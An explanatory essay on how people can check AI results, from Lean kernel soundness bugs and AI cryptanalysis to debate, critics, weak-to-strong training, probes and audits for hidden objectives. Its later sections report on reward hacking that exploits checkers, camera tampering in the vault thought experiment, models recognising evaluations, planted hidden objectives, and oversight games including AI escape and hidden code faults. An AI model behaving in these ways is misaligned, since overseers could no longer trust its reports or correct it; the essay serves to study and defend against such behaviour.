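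A Lean proof may differ from the written argument even when both state the same theorem. When an AI system translates a paper into Lean, it can repair or replace a faulty step until the code compiles. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's announced result on the equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst case and does not cast doubt on short, carefully vetted statements. It does not weaken Alpöge's result either, because the volunteers certified the Lean code itself, whether or not it matches the written versions he chose not to release.

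### Errors in the checker

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written separately in a different language. The disproof used a gap in the kernel's checks that would have let anyone prove anything.

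*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains how both checkers failed. Each had a bug unrelated to the other's, and the proof happened to exploit both. The nanoda bug had already been fixed, but the check used a week-old version. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its programmers had copied that part of the official design, much as several Go programs share KataGo's blind spot for circular groups.

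Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical of independent checkers in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura described a search in which OpenAI's Daniel Selsam, using an AI specialised in security, found more mistakes in the Lean kernel, all of which Nanoda caught. Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs, so Paulson may still be right about proofs that people wanted to publish, but the search is good evidence that a second checker is worth running.

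A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker works. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Some trust is still necessary, because the proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent and was itself checked by Lean's official kernel. A fault in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could also cause a wrong answer. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Breitner guarded against this by producing a second version in another language, which is unlikely to have the same fault.

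Reward hacking makes these precautions sensible, because a system trained to get proofs accepted would also be rewarded for exploiting a bug in the kernel. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to. For the Riemann proof, the volunteers ran the checkers on an exported file that could not execute any code, so nothing hidden in the original could have changed the result. A false proof would have had to pass the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche.

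### A certified proof without an explanation

Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but have only begun to learn why. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further statements in classical language. The guide does not prove any of the 13 outright, and it relies partly on the Lean code. The kernel has checked the code but not the prose, so readers of a guide like this also face the problem that Bastounis and colleagues describe.

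Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. All six checkers that Rubinstein ran accepted it. A shorter proof should be easier to study, although the version they intended for people to read is about 300,000 lines long.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. Torres recounts that within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, so mathematicians could not rely on Masullo's reasoning even though they could follow it. They could rely on Alpöge's theorem without being able to follow it.

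Even a proof that has been checked is less useful if people do not understand it. Mathematicians often get more from the ideas in a proof than from the theorem, because they can adapt the ideas to other problems. Someone who wants a similar result for a different function cannot easily adapt a proof they do not understand, so they would have to ask an AI system for a new one and check that too.

### Reproducing the attack on HAWK

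Most results have no formal proof, but some come with code that other people can run. HAWK was a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only someone with the secret key should be able to produce one.

HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much better attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement,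 as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. An attack on a 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, while at 64 bits it takes 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer.

A sceptic can test such an attack without following the mathematics. She generates a new pair of keys on her own computer, hands over the public key and keeps the secret one. Then she picks a message and asks the attacker to sign it. If the signature is valid under the public key, the attack works. Checking the signature takes a fraction of a second. The attacker can't have prepared it in advance because the keys are new, and a lucky guess is too improbable to matter.

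This test works only for attacks that are practical to run. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the full attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version that serves as a challenge for attackers, in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger keys can still take too much computation to break, even if an attack halves their strength. For those, experts have to follow the argument about how the required computation grows with key size, and check its predictions on keys small enough to break.

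Mythos Preview's other result that day was even harder to reproduce. The model sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack still requires the cipher to encrypt an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody can run it in full to see whether it succeeds. This may be one reason why people took longer to check the findings than the model took to produce them. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* reports that researchers took weeks to validate them.

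Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, built their method around checks that take little effort. Their AI agents propose large numbers of possible attacks, nearly all of them wrong, and the researchers never treat a model's claim as evidence. They accept a finding only if it comes with an exact witness, meaning a concrete object that demonstrates the flaw, and a control that would expose a false positive. For one hash function, which is supposed to give different messages different fingerprints, the witness was a pair of readable messages of equal length with the same fingerprint. Anyone can compute the two fingerprints and compare them. The researchers found that eight published designs fail to do what their designers had promised.

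Outsiders can reproduce a result only if the finders publish it. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the two companies confirmed they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record. Secrecy is easy to defend here because a published attack would help criminals before anyone had replaced the algorithms. But most cryptographers have to take the agency's word that the discovery is valid, whereas they could test the attack on HAWK themselves.

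### Counting cancers in a randomised trial

Doctors can check an AI system's readings of mammograms by waiting to see which women turn out to have cancer. Nobody can prove that a mammogram shows cancer the way Lean proves a theorem, and running the same system on the same image again only produces the same answer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the first, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the second, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and usually one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. These radiologists could also see what the system had marked as suspicious.

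Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, health and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. Any difference in results must therefore come from the way of reading or from chance. A shortcut that led the system to miss cancers would have worsened its results, even if nobody had suspected the shortcut.

The women's later diagnoses also provided a better answer key than a panel of radiologists could. If a woman is told her mammogram is clear and a lump she finds a year later turns out to be cancer, her doctors record it as an interval cancer, one diagnosed between screenings.

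| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

This is strong evidence that the combined system finds more cancers, but it is less clear how much the women benefit. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Counts of this size differ by about 13 by chance, so the drop was not statistically significant. Since random groups of this size should have similar numbers of tumours, most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or not at all. Finding a tumour early can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms leads to needless treatment. To learn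 how often each happened, researchers would have to follow the women for much longer and compare how many in each group develop advanced cancer or die.

The trial also tested only one product, used in one way by Swedish radiologists. A hospital that lets the same system read mammograms alone, or buys scanners of a different make, cannot assume it will get the same results.

### How much a clean record proves

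A randomised trial is expensive, so organisations often rely on a record of past use instead. Suppose a system has handled *n* cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, statisticians commonly ask which value of *p* would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

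(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If there are no failures in *n* independent cases, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* (the rule of three).

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
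|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

A record of 10,000 cases without a failure is reassuring for a system that will handle a few hundred more, but if a health service uses the system 10 million times, the same record is compatible with as many as 3,000 failures. The true number may well be far lower, since the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate. A single failure among the *n* cases raises that limit to about 4.7/*n*.

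The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. If people cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, a record with no reported failures may only mean that nobody recognised them.

It is also easy to overestimate how independent test cases are. Suppose an AI X-ray reader fails on every image from certain models of scanner, and a hospital tests it on 10,000 images from 20 scanners. The strength of the test then depends on the number of scanners, not the number of images. Even if the reader makes no errors on those 20, it could still fail on about 14% of all scanners. This arithmetic does not apply when an opponent chooses the cases. KataGo's long record against ordinary players did not predict its losses to opponents who targeted its weaknesses.

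### Storms outside the training data

A good record most often misleads because conditions have changed. Weather forecasting is a clean test of this, because every forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days. Traditional forecasting programs use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will move. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, and on average the best of them have matched or beaten the traditional programs. However, the AI models' training data includes no storm stronger than any on record.

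In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose. They trained one version of an AI model called FourCastNet on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data with every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above removed (the scale goes up to 5). They then tested both versions on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

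The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather overall, but the one trained without strong storms could not accurately forecast the category 5 cyclones. It had not learned from weak storms how a strong one develops. A forecaster comparing 10,000 ordinary days of results from each version would have found no meaningful difference. The rule of three would have given both the same low limit on their failure rate, but that limit holds only for days like those in the record.

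The researchers also trained versions of the model on data that left out strong cyclones from just one ocean region. These versions had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. So a model can cope with an event that is new to one place if its training data include similar events from another. This is a reason for a hospital to prefer a system trained on patients from many places, although such training would not help with a disease that is new everywhere.

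The experiment used only one model, and newer ones may extrapolate better. But Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in several other leading AI models, without removing any data. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, they compared forecasts of record heat, cold and wind with those of the main European physics-based program. The AI models had larger errors at nearly all forecast lengths and tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be. Their temperature errors grew the further an event went beyond the old record.

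Forecasters can run both kinds of model and treat a large disagreement as a warning, because the physics-based model does not depend on past storms in the same way. An independent method matters most in cases where a good average score is least informative. The outcome would also show which model was right, but only after the storm had reached the coast.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these checks need a trustworthy standard, such as a kernel, a public key or a later diagnosis. Benchmarks usually rely on answers that people wrote. Once a system becomes as good as those people, an answer marked wrong may be correct, and the error may be in the answer they wrote.

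In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The problems were well defined and had never been published, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. A typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers were at first marked wrong, but when the researchers rechecked them, they found that the model was right and the human solutions contained errors.

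Errors in an answer key can make a test rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose the key to a 50-question test contains four errors. A system that answers every question correctly scores 46, while a system whose only mistakes are the four in the key scores 50. No system can raise its score by answering those four questions correctly.

Researchers naturally recheck the questions where the system's answer differs from the answer key. This finds errors like those in TheoPhysEval, but it misses mistakes that the system and the key share, which stay marked as correct. Shared mistakes are quite likely if the system learned from the same textbooks as the people who wrote the key. Because only mismatches are rechecked, corrections to the key can only raise the system's score. A fairer procedure also rechecks a random sample of the answers that matched.

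The researchers could correct the physics answer key because an expert could redo a disputed calculation in a day. Settling a disagreement is also easier than solving the original problem, since the expert can compare the two solutions and look for the line where they first differ. If each problem had taken a team a year, the researchers might have left the human answers in place and reported a lower score. Even the corrected result is less precise than it looks, because with one failure in 50, the true failure rate on similar problems could still be as high as 9%.

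### Tasks that none of these checks covers

Some claims are hard to check because they say that something does not exist. An attack on a cipher comes with evidence that people can check, but the claim that a cipher has no weakness usually does not. Before the model found a serious attack on HAWK, the best evidence available for its safety was that two years of review had found none. When an AI system examines a new cipher and reports no flaws, people again know only that a search found nothing. A proof can sometimes rule out attacks, but only of the kinds that someone has defined.

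In other tasks, the outcome comes too late or cannot be compared with the alternative. Suppose an AI system advises a coastal city to build a sea wall four metres high instead of six. Nobody can prove what the city should want. The city cannot build both walls and see which does better, and decades may pass before a flood tests the one it chose. If no flood comes, the residents won't know whether the advice was good or they were lucky. Engineers can check parts of the plan, such as the strength of the concrete and the budget arithmetic, but they can judge the whole recommendation only by following the reasons for it. If they cannot understand those reasons, they have no independent way to tell whether the advice is good.

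## Helping human judges with other AI systems and by inspecting internals

A city that cannot wait for a flood to test an AI system's advice on its sea wall could ask a second system to look for mistakes in the plan, or have two systems argue for different heights. Researchers could also examine the numbers inside the system that gave the advice, looking for results it computed but did not report. Most tests of these methods use language models and tasks whose answers the researchers already know.

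### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary vault to explain the difficulty. An AI system controls the vault's machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the security camera will show. The system searches many plans and carries out one whose predicted video people like. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the video. A plan that protects the diamond produces a video people like, but so does a plan that lets someone steal it and tamper with the camera.

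If the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will show a diamond that is no longer there, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. This is latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has but does not output. An obvious way to extract it is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can provide the answers for simple cases in which they are sure what happened, and hope that the reporter will also answer truthfully in cases they cannot follow.

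But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" answers from the predictor's internal representation of the vault. A "human simulator" answers with what it predicts a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | Video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door locks and the thief leaves | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
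| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| The thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | Obvious photograph | No | No |
| The thief tampers with the camera undetectably | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the first three cases reliably. On those, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so the training data cannot favour the truthful one. If people label 1,000 cases and a trick fools them in five, five of the direct translator's answers will differ from the labels, while the human simulator's will all match, so training will favour the human simulator.

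This argument shows only that the training could fail. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already has a model of the scene. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they count one plausible counterexample as a failure. They also consider adding more cameras and accept that independent sensors are worth having, but they object that a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all of them.

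The Alignment Research Center, which published their work, later held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal based on pairs of cases with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one case and gone in the other. A human simulator must answer the same way in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. However, a reporter could also vary its answers with something irrelevant, such as the weather outside the vault, and a reward for variation alone would not separate the two kinds of reporter.

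### Sandwiching

Researchers need a way to test whether a method helps people judge work they could not judge alone. In 2021 Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which uses a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, a model might know more medicine than most people but less than specialists. Non-experts use the model to answer medical questions without help from doctors, who then score the answers. If the non-experts come close to the doctors' standard, the method has helped them get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do.

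The non-experts represent people in a future where no one knows the subject better than the AI system. The doctors provide the answer key, which nobody would have in that future.

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. People answered difficult questions while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. They did substantially better than they had without help, and better than the model alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes as well as accepting correct answers. But a stronger model's remaining errors may be much harder to spot.

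### Debate

In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 and showed that debaters could help a judge with limited information classify images.

Suppose system A argues for a four-metre sea wall and system B for one of six metres. B points out that A's plan assumes no storm surge above 2.5 metres. A replies that the harbour has never had one. B then cites the harbour log, which records a surge of 3.1 metres in 1953. The judge may know nothing about coastal engineering but can check the log. Debate works best when each reply narrows the disagreement like this until it depends on something the judge can check. It works badly when a debater can make an argument that sounds convincing but is too complicated for the judge to evaluate. Theorists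 call this the obfuscated-arguments problem and have designed forms of debate to reduce it.

Early experiments gave mixed results. In several, judges answered questions about a long passage that only the debaters could read. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that these judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. The advantage shrank when judges could read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when no information was hidden from judges, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer alone. So some of the benefit came from debaters passing on evidence rather than from exposing bad arguments.

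In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people and no hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose judges so that about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

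| What the judges saw | Right before | Right after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| A debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| A debate, with a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but guessing could account for much of it. The judges chose between two statements, so if the debate had only confused them and they had then guessed, their score would have risen from 41% to about 50%. Judges with a single adviser started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised their score. The 507 people were split across five experiments, about 100 in each, so the debate judges' final score of 57.6% could be off by about ten points either way. The result for weighted voting is harder to dismiss.

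Carro and colleagues also say the benefit transfers to related subtopics. Their *p*-value of 1.0 does not support this, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

Results for AI judges varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell with debate from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). This matters because developers need far more judgements than people can provide and would like to use AI judges for most of them.

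Developers can also use debate in training by rewarding whichever debater convinces the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 with different results. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on feedback from an AI model. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

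### AI critics

A simpler aid is a critic, a second model that looks for faults in the first model's answer before the judge decides whether to accept it. Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that written critiques from a model helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues showed the same for computer code in 2024. Critics also report faults that don't exist. Larger models make better critics, but their own answers are harder to criticise, so it is unclear which effect will be stronger as models improve.

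Invented objections can outnumber real ones even when the critic catches most mistakes. Suppose ten of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic objects to nine of those ten but also to 18 of the 90 correct answers. Only a third of its 27 objections are real. A judge who accepts them all will throw out 18 correct answers along with the nine wrong ones. Looking into each objection lets the judge catch the same nine mistakes and keep the correct answers.

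In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that this difference between judges is crucial. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of it either agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge heard only the first model defend its answer. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

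| Task | Strong model | Judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant and the other two results are not. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections and accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge checked much less than it did without a critic. It tended to report the disagreement instead of resolving it.

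Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. That suggests a shorter procedure in which the critic makes only one statement. Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis. All the judges were AI models, so the study does not show how often a tired human reviewer would check the critic's objections.

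### Weak-to-strong training

Debate and critics try to improve the judge's verdicts. Weak-to-strong training accepts that the verdicts will contain errors and asks whether a strong model can learn to do better than the labels it trains on. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023, using a small model in place of human supervisors. They trained the small model on a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones:

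share of gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 78%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered 18 of the 30 points between the teacher and the copy, or 60% of the gap. In the OpenAI experiments, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

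A student model can outperform its teacher because it learned a great deal before it was trained on the teacher's labels. For example, a large language model already has some notion of whether a film review is positive, and the labels mainly show it which notion to use. If the teacher's mistakes are random, no simple rule reproduces them, so the student does better by following the notion it already has.

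Human mistakes are often systematic. If a trick regularly fools people, "what people believe" is a consistent pattern that a strong student could learn perfectly, which would make it the human simulator described earlier. Results with a small model as the teacher are therefore most relevant where the small model's mistakes resemble human ones, and nobody can check this resemblance on tasks where people do not recognise their own mistakes.

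### What happens as the gap widens

All these aids are forms of scalable oversight, the attempt to let weaker judges reliably supervise stronger systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly they lose their power as the system pulls ahead of the judge. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat oversight, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

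1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer rated 400 points below the opponent wins about 9% of the time.

A model's skill at one of these games may not rise at the same rate as its general ability. The researchers therefore plotted the game ratings against the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and fitted lines to the results. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

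| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so at this gap the judge learns almost nothing from the debate. Success falls further as the gap grows, though in debate it cannot fall far below 50%.

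The slopes of the lines are more encouraging for debate. Stronger models were better judges, but they were hardly any better at winning debates regardless of the truth. In the code game, general ability helped the side hiding the fault more than the side looking for it, because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked, not because their faults were harder to spot.

The percentages already assume that the overseers work in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so their chances of success multiply. If one big step has a 40% chance of success, four smaller steps that each succeed 85% of the time are better, with a combined chance of 52%. If each succeeds only 75% of the time, the combined chance is 32% and the single step is better. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the same problem, describes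 a related proposal from 2018 called recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict human preferences help train increasingly capable successors.

These estimates come from simple games, and Engels and colleagues had to tell the models to behave deceptively. The estimates are also valid only if the stages are independent. If the models learned from similar data, they could all share a blind spot, just as the weakness with circular groups carried over from one Go program to another. The real chance of success could then be higher or lower than the product of the chances for each stage.

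### From tasks with answers to tasks without them

Every figure so far comes from a task with an answer key, because researchers cannot otherwise measure whether judges improved. Elasky and colleagues say they have not shown that their result holds for tasks without one.

There are reasons to expect weaker results. In the programming tasks, a critic could point to an input that makes the program give the wrong output, and the judge could work through it. An objection to a sea wall might concern how much weight the city should give to people not yet born. The judge can't settle that by checking a log, so the critic's greater knowledge may not help the judge.

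Researchers also use answer keys to choose their methods. They can discard a critic that misleads its judge because the problem shows up in the scores. A city council with no answer key would see only that the critic was persuasive. It could first test the critic on old projects whose results are known, but it would have to assume that the new project is similar. The same assumption failed when a weather model trained without strong cyclones had to forecast a category 5 storm.

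Specialised systems, such as protein models and models that read X-rays, output structures or probabilities and cannot defend them in a debate. Two language models could debate whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour, but if the X-ray model relies on a pattern that no doctor or debater can see, neither side can bring it up. For such systems, looking inside the network is more direct than debate.

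### Probes

A probe is a small formula for predicting one fact from a network's activations, the internal numbers the network computes for a given input. Researchers fit it to examples where they already know the fact. The last layer that Gichoya and colleagues trained to identify race from a diagnostic network's activations was a probe.

Probes take little compute to run, so developers can apply them to everything a model does. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that can detect the hacking as it happens. Goodfire sells such tools, so it has an interest in the result.

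Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to work on grammar between 2016 and 2019, which identified many kinds of information in networks. They caution that researchers must still think carefully about what they can conclude from finding such information. For example, the X-ray studies showed that a network can contain information about race without using it.

The vault problem also affects probes. Suppose researchers fit a probe for "the diamond is there" using cases that people have labelled. In all of those cases, the diamond is there exactly when a person would think it is. The probe might pick up whether the diamond is there or whether a person would think so, and these differ only in cases that nobody can label. A probe for reward hacking has the same weakness if its training examples include only hacks that people recognised.

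### Extracting features and translating activity into text

A probe finds only what someone decided to look for. Feature extraction instead looks for recurring patterns in the activations, usually with sparse autoencoders like those that found motifs in protein models. By mid-2024, researchers could apply the method to language models with billions of parameters. People, or other models, then have to work out what each feature means. One of the weaknesses Barez and colleagues list is that the features can change when researchers repeat the extraction with a different random seed, so some may reflect the extraction more than the model.

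Researchers turned to this method because single neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. He attributes the mixing to ordinary design problems in the early networks, and reports that with newer designs, 99–100% of the neurons in an image network's last layer are easy to interpret. He calls the idea a working hypothesis. If he is right, auditors could study neurons directly.

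A newer approach translates activations into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a description. The other predicts the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the predicted numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

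This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. CycleGAN's two networks were arranged similarly, and the first learned to hide details in its maps for the second to use. Two language models could in principle do the same with odd choices of words. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation. Researchers could check for hidden details, much as the noise test did with CycleGAN's maps, by rewording each description without changing its meaning and seeing whether the second model can still rebuild the activations.

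The team used the method in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although it never wrote this. This matters to an auditor because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The researchers confirmed their case studies by independent methods.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another tool, the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. They report, as a preliminary result, that it showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

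The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to use a predictor's internals without translating them. In the vault example, it tries to separate predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay. The method learns how the predictor normally arrives at a video of a diamond, using cases in which people know the diamond is safe. If the predictor later arrives at the same video by an unusual internal route, the system raises an alarm. People would not need to understand either route, but they would have to investigate many false alarms, because a good new plan can also be unusual.

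### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a problem planted in a language model. The researchers trained the model to do whatever it predicted the automatic graders used in training would overrate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams used feature extraction, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to provoke the behaviour. Because they had both the weights and the data, we cannot tell from this game which mattered more, and four teams are too few for a reliable success rate. But the result does suggest that outside auditors who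 can only exchange messages with a model are at a serious disadvantage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since given some evidence that a model's internals can be enough to investigate it without its training data. They had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with a tool for translating activations into text did better than agents without it, and could succeed even when they had no access to that data.

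In both exercises, the researchers knew what the auditors were supposed to find. An auditor of a real model does not know whether there is anything to find, so a search that turns up nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no problems. Planted problems may also be unusually easy to find. Taylor, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), thinks that auditors can usually find hidden goals that a model is aware of having. In his view, problems that a model cannot itself detect are much harder to catch. A shortcut in an X-ray reader is one of these harder problems, since the network cannot describe how it reaches its answers.

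### Useful tools that are not yet a main defence

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains how Anthropic's team changed its plans in response to such results. The team had long aimed at a complete account of how neural networks work, built from parts that people can interpret, but this has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating internal activity into text. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

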